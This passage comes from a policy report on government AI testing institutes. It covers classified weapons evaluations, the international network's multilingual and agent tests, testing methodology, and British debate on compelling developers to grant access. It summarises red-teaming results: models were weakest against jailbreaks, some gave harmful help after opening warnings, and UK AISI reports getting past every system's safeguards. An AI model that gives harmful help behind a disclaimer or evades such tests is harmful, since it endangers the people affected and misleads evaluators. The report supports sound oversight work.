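| Australia's institute | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| France's INESIA | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Kenya | No institute identified | No institute identified | No institute identified |
| China (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Tested in 2025 | Tested in 2025 | Not established |

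### Why so little is public

A tester has to know the right answer to a question about a weapon to mark a model's response. In nuclear physics, that answer may be a state secret, and a list of questions with correct answers would help anyone trying to build a bomb. Only people with security clearance can write or mark such a test. They have to run it on secure computers because the questions alone may reveal what a government considers important, and a correct answer from the model may itself count as classified.

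A developer's own engineers may not have clearance to read what their model wrote about nuclear weapons, so the government can tell them that something is wrong but not exactly what. An institute in a country without nuclear weapons may have nobody who can tell whether the model is right.

Biology is more open than nuclear weapons research. Much of the relevant knowledge is in journals and university courses, so a civilian institute can hire virologists and write its own test questions. This probably explains much of the difference between the biological and nuclear columns of the table. Another reason is that a nuclear weapon requires material that is extremely hard to get and that a chatbot can't supply, so more knowledge may make less difference there than in biology.

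Even biological tests need suitable premises once they involve laboratory work. The Massachusetts trial took place in a laboratory with formal biosafety rules, which all participants were trained to follow. Few AI institutes own such a laboratory. UK AISI has a natural partner in the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose Porton Down site is getting £580 million as part of a new network of biosecurity centres. Small institutes are likely to depend on a defence ministry or a public health agency, each with its own rules on what it may publish.

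Publishing test results can also help attackers. A ranking of models by how much they help with biological weapons would show an attacker which one to use. Even a report that found little risk could be useful to an attacker if it explained where the model went wrong. UK AISI withholds the details of its riskiest tasks for this reason, and it described the chemistry and biology results in its Trends Report as only a subset of its evaluations.

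A government's silence about testing is therefore weak evidence that it does none, but how weak depends on the country. The United States has the laboratories, the cleared staff and agreements with most of the leading developers, so someone there has very likely tested a 2026 model on nuclear questions. India has nuclear scientists, but its institute has no known director, and another part of government would probably have run any such test. In Kenya, the simplest explanation for the silence is that nobody is testing.

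A government could reduce this uncertainty at little risk by publishing which of the four kinds of weapon its testers cover and when they last tested a new model. It would not need to release any test questions or scores.

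## Joint testing through the international network

The Network's members have published three joint tests of AI models. The latest took place in July 2025, so none covers a 2026 frontier model. Since then, the members have mostly worked on agreeing how to test. This work helps a small institute run better tests, but it doesn't give the institute access to unreleased models or to larger institutes' secret findings.

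### Ten members and a new name

The American centre founded the Network in November 2024, six months after the Seoul agreement. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they removed "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator for 2026.

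Members have given different reasons for the change. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers linked better measurement to public trust, which they want to build so that more people use AI. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

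CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the change as a move away from a "narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks". Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names, and no prominent critic seems to have explained what the Network lost by dropping the word. The most likely complaint is that "safety" gave a reason for testing, and that people can measure a model without asking whether it is dangerous. The San Diego meeting even left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm. Still, the new name fits the Network's work, because the members have never jointly decided whether a model is safe to release.

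### Ten languages, two models

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise in November 2024. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) compared the members' roles in all three of the network's exercises. They found that the pilot's leaders reported results for Swahili and Yoruba with no documented African role in the analysis.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests. Singapore's institute led them and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

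The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Members translated the prompts or checked machine translations, though some languages had only part of the set. Singapore ran the prompts using its Moonshot software, and a third model graded the answers. People at the institutes then graded the answers in languages they knew, and their grades overrode the model's.

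On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

The most useful finding was that the grading model disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. These rates of disagreement are as large as the gaps between languages, so a laboratory that relied on automatic grading could easily have ranked the languages wrongly. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, the testers asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock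 of a named person's hair. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grading model accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

English scored surprisingly low on privacy, about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Assuming typical scores and independent answers, the standard error with 148 privacy prompts is about 4 points for the first gap and 5 for the second. Comparing English with the best of several languages also makes a gap more likely to appear by chance, so the 8-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference, while the 14-point gap is stronger evidence.

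Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test to see whether the computing environment changed the results. They kept the same test settings but ran the models in slightly different environments. Singapore had also run the English test three times and the Japanese test twice. It judged the repeated runs consistent enough to analyse a single run per language, though Vij and colleagues recommend several runs in future.

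Testers in different countries also applied different laws. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, written to test for copyright misuse, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the question was harmless under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

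Another laboratory would struggle to repeat the exercise exactly. The report lists the scores under "Model A" and "Model B" without identifying which is which. It also lists both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That is right for Gemma 2, but Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion, so either the size or the name seems to be wrong.

### Who ran the agents

Singapore and Britain led the third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. The United States did not take part. Australia, France, Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran tests or variations on them. Kenya wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but a lead institute ran them and scored the results with its own tools. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

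Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a joint testing exercise doesn't make a country able to evaluate models independently. In all three exercises, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya went from grading answers in the second exercise to designing tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. There is no record of Canada doing so either, and Canada is much richer, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles.

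Having one institute run all the tests makes the results easier to compare. If each country tests its own language on its own computers, differences between the computers get mixed up with differences between the languages. But a country that only translates and grades will not learn to run a test on its own. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. With one leader for each part, the results within that part would stay comparable, and the extra cost should be small for open-weight models.

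Their paper also describes a Kenyan AI safety institute with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly recorded dedicated computing power. This is better evidence that Kenya has an institute than anything its government appears to have published.

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to widen the group that decides what to measure. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposed linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers and the backing of all 193 UN members. That could give countries outside the Network some influence over its priorities, but they would still need models and computers to run their own tests.

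### From principles to a testing guide

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what members agreed in San Diego. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before designing it
- aim for either the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on that purpose
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
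- publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work
- describe each evaluation separately, with its uncertainties
- explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can understand
- consider different languages and cultures

By these standards the language exercise should have matched its scores to named models.

Besides the question about risk models, members left four others open at the meeting: what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

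The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers three institutes had offered by July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. France's INESIA advised testers with little money to identify which decision a result could change, then start with a light test and go further only if it finds something. Singapore recommended testing systems in realistic environments and examining how they reach a result as well as the result itself. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible, except for sensitive material such as CBRN and cyber datasets.

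The Network's guide to automated evaluations, completed the same month, turned the principles into practical instructions. One of its main warnings is against tuning a test and scoring the model on the same questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, however the tester words the prompt. If the tester tries 20 wordings, the best will typically score about 59% by luck alone.

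The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing test questions into three sets. The tester uses two to five questions to explore the model's behaviour, 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This prevents the false gain that comes from tuning and scoring on the same questions, but it makes the score less precise because fewer questions count towards it. A 100-question test leaves about 25 for the final score, and a model that gets 80% of those right has a standard error of 8 points. With that much error, the tester could not reliably distinguish two models that were 10 points apart. The network's members acknowledge that the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages.

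Under the guide, testers who compare models should always grade the answers by the same criteria, but may need different prompts to get each model's best performance. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, which is what a small institute most needs when it reads a larger one's report. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Can a small institute rely on a larger one's results?

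A country can usually rely on another country's test if it found a dangerous capability, but not if it found none. Once UK AISI has documented a model completing a cyber-attack, other countries don't need to repeat the test, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used too little computing power. Results for one model also don't carry over to another. In the February 2025 exercise, the two models' Swahili scores differed by up to 31 points.

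A small institute would need access to the model to check a result. Anyone can share an open-weight model, but sharing a closed one requires the developer's consent. UK AISI lost early access to some American models for part of autumn 2026, so it probably could not guarantee Kenya access to a closed model.

Two laboratories testing the same model may get different results, because a company that hosts a model may store its weights less precisely to save money or limit how much text the model can handle. The Network's members advise testers to try a few questions first and compare the scores with the developer's.

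Sharing test questions can spoil the test, because a model may do well from memory if the questions end up in its training data. Questions about weapons or hacking may also help an attacker. A larger institute can avoid these problems by running a smaller one's questions and returning the answers, much as Singapore did with the translated prompts. The smaller institute then chooses what to ask, but has to go back to its partner whenever an answer needs a follow-up.

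Raw transcripts would let a small institute check the work without running the model. They can show whether a model found the answers online, misunderstood its instructions or refused without the grader noticing. The Network's members recommend keeping the full logs of both the tested model and the grading model, along with the exact model version and settings. Singapore could share the answers from the language tests fairly easily because they came from open-weight models. But if a model helped with biological weapons during a test, the transcript would contain the dangerous answer, and a transcript from an unreleased model might reveal the developer's secrets. A summary avoids both problems, but the small institute has to trust whoever wrote it.

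Sharing classified findings depends on intelligence alliances, whose members differ from the Network's. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share more information about AI security and to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Only four of the Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Japan or Kenya would need another agreement to receive the same reports, and might get a conclusion without the evidence. Even Britain and Canada promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

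### Britain's offer and the promised standards

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham said he was opening up "the capabilities and expertise" of UK AISI to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office announcement doesn't specify which countries can apply, who will pay or whether the offer includes test results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says Britain has often helped other countries set up institutes, so training and advice should be easy to provide. It would be even more useful for UK AISI to test closed models with other countries' questions, but developers would probably have to agree.

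UK AISI does not appear to have published the international standards that Burnham promised before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Its October paper on best practice predates that promise. In it, the institute warned that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. Standards based on that view would have to cover models that companies use internally as well as those they are about to release.

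Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign his AI compact at their November 2027 summit, but Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Technical cooperation may be easier than a political agreement, because institutes can adopt a common test method without their leaders signing a compact. UK AISI's October paper names the American centre as a partner in its testing and research.

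On 3 December Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, still described the standards as future work, saying during a visit to India that the two countries would develop them together with others, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. India is not in the Network, so this could give it a say in testing methods without joining.

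## Should the bodies that test models be able to compel developers?

In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees called for a British regulator with legal power over AI developers. The government has not agreed to create one, so UK AISI still needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model. The debate over compulsion is mostly about unreleased models, since anyone can test a public one.

### The case for asking

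A company may tell a partner things it would not tell a regulator. A law can oblige it to hand over a model and certain documents, but testers also want to know which weaknesses worry its engineers, and no law can list those in advance. Araujo, Fort and Guest argued for institutes without powers in their 2024 study. Iyer (2024) wrote in *From Safety to Innovation* that the institutes need good relations with AI companies to get hold of their models.

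The evidence only partly supports the study's claim that a lack of powers helps an institute keep its expertise. UK AISI, which has no powers, has attracted many specialists even though it pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. But the Japanese and American institutes also lack powers, and they are much smaller. The EU's AI Office has struggled to hire largely because of its pay scales, which would be the same without its power to impose fines.

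Britain could also lose its access to models before release if it tried to compel developers. In August 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called that access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. If he believes that, he has good reason not to threaten the companies that grant the access.

Meta and Microsoft told a parliamentary committee that they broadly supported Britain's approach to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Their support is weak evidence that the approach works, because a company that can refuse a test has an interest in keeping that option.

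### The case for compelling

A developer can withdraw voluntary access at any time. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had complained in September that the committee had difficulty meeting UK AISI.

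A tester that wants to be invited back may also soften its findings. Iyer describes this as a fear of "regulatory capture", where an official body comes to serve the industry it is meant to check. Direct evidence of capture is hard to find. UK AISI has announced that it got past the safeguards of every system it tried, which counts against this fear. But it has withheld the names of many models it tested, and Korea's institute still lets companies object to publication. Legal powers would solve only part of the problem, because regulators also depend on companies for information.

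Nobody has to act on a bad result, either. Developers told Byrne's committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. If UK AISI gave two companies the same worrying result, one could therefore delay its model while the other launched. The company that delayed would lose customers to its rival. A rule that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

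Companies sometimes restrain themselves. On 30 November Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported. No British authority had the power to order the delay or to stop Anthropic from ending it early.

Amodei wants legislation. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI laws that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That makes it harder to argue that any legal demand would drive the leading companies away. However, rules can favour large companies, which can afford audits more easily than their smaller rivals. A House of Lords committee warned in February 2024 of regulatory capture in a market that a few firms might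 dominate, but it still called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024)).

### Evidence from London and Brussels

UK AISI lost early access to some American models in September and regained it within weeks. The loss supports one argument for compulsion, that voluntary access can end even when the institute has done nothing wrong. But ministers restored access by negotiation, probably faster than a court would have settled a dispute over a statute, which is an argument against compulsion.

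But the White House had asked for the restriction, and a British law would have bound the companies, not the White House. UK AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Claude Mythos 5.1. Presumably the EU's AI Office didn't have it either, though by then it could legally demand access to models on the European market. The dispute is therefore better evidence of the risk of depending on foreign developers than of what a British statute could have achieved.

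The EU's powers took effect only in August 2026. In the first four months, the AI Office sent questions and announced no evaluations, while UK AISI tested new frontier models with developers' voluntary cooperation. Supporters of voluntary testing can reasonably cite that difference, but four months is too short to judge the AI Office. UK AISI took about seven months from its launch to its pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

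The leading companies have not left Europe over the new powers, but so far they have only had to answer questions. A demand for a model with its safeguards removed would be a harder test of their willingness to stay.

One small piece of evidence goes against the argument for partnership, which predicts that companies will tell regulators less if regulators can compel them. Commission officials said that OpenAI told them about its July incident before it became public. OpenAI took three months to tell Australia, which had no comparable AI law, about the Medicare breach. The incidents differed, and the Commission learned of some other cases from the press, so this comparison can't show that the EU's law led OpenAI to report sooner.

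### Can a national law reach a developer abroad?

A country can usually enforce its rules on a foreign company that sells there, because the company wants to keep its customers in that country. How much the country can demand depends on how much those customers are worth to the company.

If Britain set its maximum fine on the EU's model, at 3% of worldwide turnover, a developer that expected to pay it more than once might prefer to leave. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion, the fine would be £600 million. That is nine months of its British sales if Britain brings in 4% of turnover (£800 million), or a year and a half if Britain brings in only 2%.

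A developer that let the testers in would pay no penalty, and giving access would cost it little compared with £800 million in annual sales. Its threat to leave Britain is therefore not a very convincing objection to a duty to give access. The threat is more convincing against a power to block releases, which could cost the developer much more. In either case, the developer is more likely to launch in Britain a few weeks late, so that British testers would see the model after American customers had begun using it.

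A duty that covered only models on sale in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 at its launch. Parliament could instead apply the duty to companies with offices or laboratories in Britain. It would then apply more easily to Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than to a company that keeps its models and most of its staff in California.

The developer's own government may also object. A British legal duty might have helped OpenAI and Anthropic in September, because they could have told the White House that they had no choice. But Washington could have responded with an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The companies would then have had to break either British or American law, and the American penalties include prison.

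### Three middle options

Lawmakers can give testers legal backing without requiring a licence for every model. The table compares three ways to do it.

| Option | Who decides | If a developer refuses | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give access, with no power to block release | The institute chooses what to test; the developer decides on release | A court or another authority fines it | The EU AI Act's access rules, though the EU can also recall models |
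| Separate regulator that uses the institute's findings | The regulator | The regulator fines it or stops the release | Korea's AI Basic Act, with much weaker penalties |
| Licensed private auditors | The auditor judges the model; the state decides who may audit | It loses customers that insist on an audit, or pays a fine if audits are compulsory | Illinois's S.B. 315, which requires outside evaluation |

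The duty to give access would change least. The Schwartz Reisman Institute noted in 2024 that people had already suggested it for UK AISI. If testers then found that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, they could warn the company, ministers and perhaps the public. The company could still launch the model, but it would find it hard to claim in court afterwards that it had not known of the danger.

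A law compelling developers to give testers access would have to specify how long testers get with a model and whether they may test a version without safeguards. The fine for refusing would also have to exceed what the company gains by it.

Byrne's committee prefers a separate regulator. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. It could pause high-risk training, prohibit a model's release or suspend a service. An advantage of this arrangement is that voters could remove the people who decide which risks are acceptable, whereas today developers make that decision.

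The drawback is that companies would start treating UK AISI's staff as the regulator's informants. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting the institute pass on the results of formal tests but keep what it learned in joint research confidential, with an exception for serious danger. The two bodies would also compete to hire from the same small group of specialists.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue for private testing firms. They want UK AISI to help set the requirements for firms that check AI used in critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service to certify those that qualify. Their plan would create demand through government contracts instead of a duty on developers. The government has an £11 million fund to develop new ways to check AI systems. Private firms can also pay specialists more than the civil service does.

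A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A stricter law could let a regulator assign the auditor and charge the developer for the audit. Private auditors would still struggle to test for nuclear risks and some biological risks without access to classified knowledge.

A duty on developers to give access to their models looks like the best first step for Britain. UK AISI already has the staff to use that access, and ministers could decide later whether they also needed a power to stop releases. They would have to name an authority to fine developers that breach the duty, but that authority would not need to judge whether a model was safe.

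### Britain's unwritten AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year later. It called for a bill outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence and suggested UK AISI as the regulator.

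On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it objected that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor prevent it. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need prior approval. The regulator would also be able to withdraw risky systems from the market, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*.

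Existing regulators had already told the committee that they would rather have more money and a body to coordinate them. At a hearing in February, the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle to regulating AI. The commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The regulators argued that bodies with knowledge of a particular field regulate AI best. This argument applies well to hiring software but less well to frontier models, which have no particular field before their release.

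Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which have their own regulator. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a drug stays the same after approval while a developer keeps updating its model. To address this, Byrne's committee says a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use should trigger a new assessment.

The government has come close to promising a law several times. Narayan told Reuters in August that he would consider compulsory testing if regulation became the right way to protect the public. On 12 October he said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), his written statement to MPs that day, said Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. He then offered to consider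 adding measures such as near-miss reporting to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but not a right to test models.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She pointed out that even the duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services that an AI agent had attacked.

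The government's 14 November deadline to answer the human rights committee passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it was unlikely to get far without government backing.

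Byrne's committee wants a government bill in the next parliamentary session, which cannot begin before 2027. Ministers normally reply to committee reports within two months, so their answer is due around 18 January.

Before he spoke to MPs on 30 November, Andy Burnham had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI improves, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office announced only one legislative change that day, an amendment to the cyber bill that commits ministers to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services. On 2 December, Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account in case of a cyber-attack, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Ministers do not appear to have announced an AI bill by early December.
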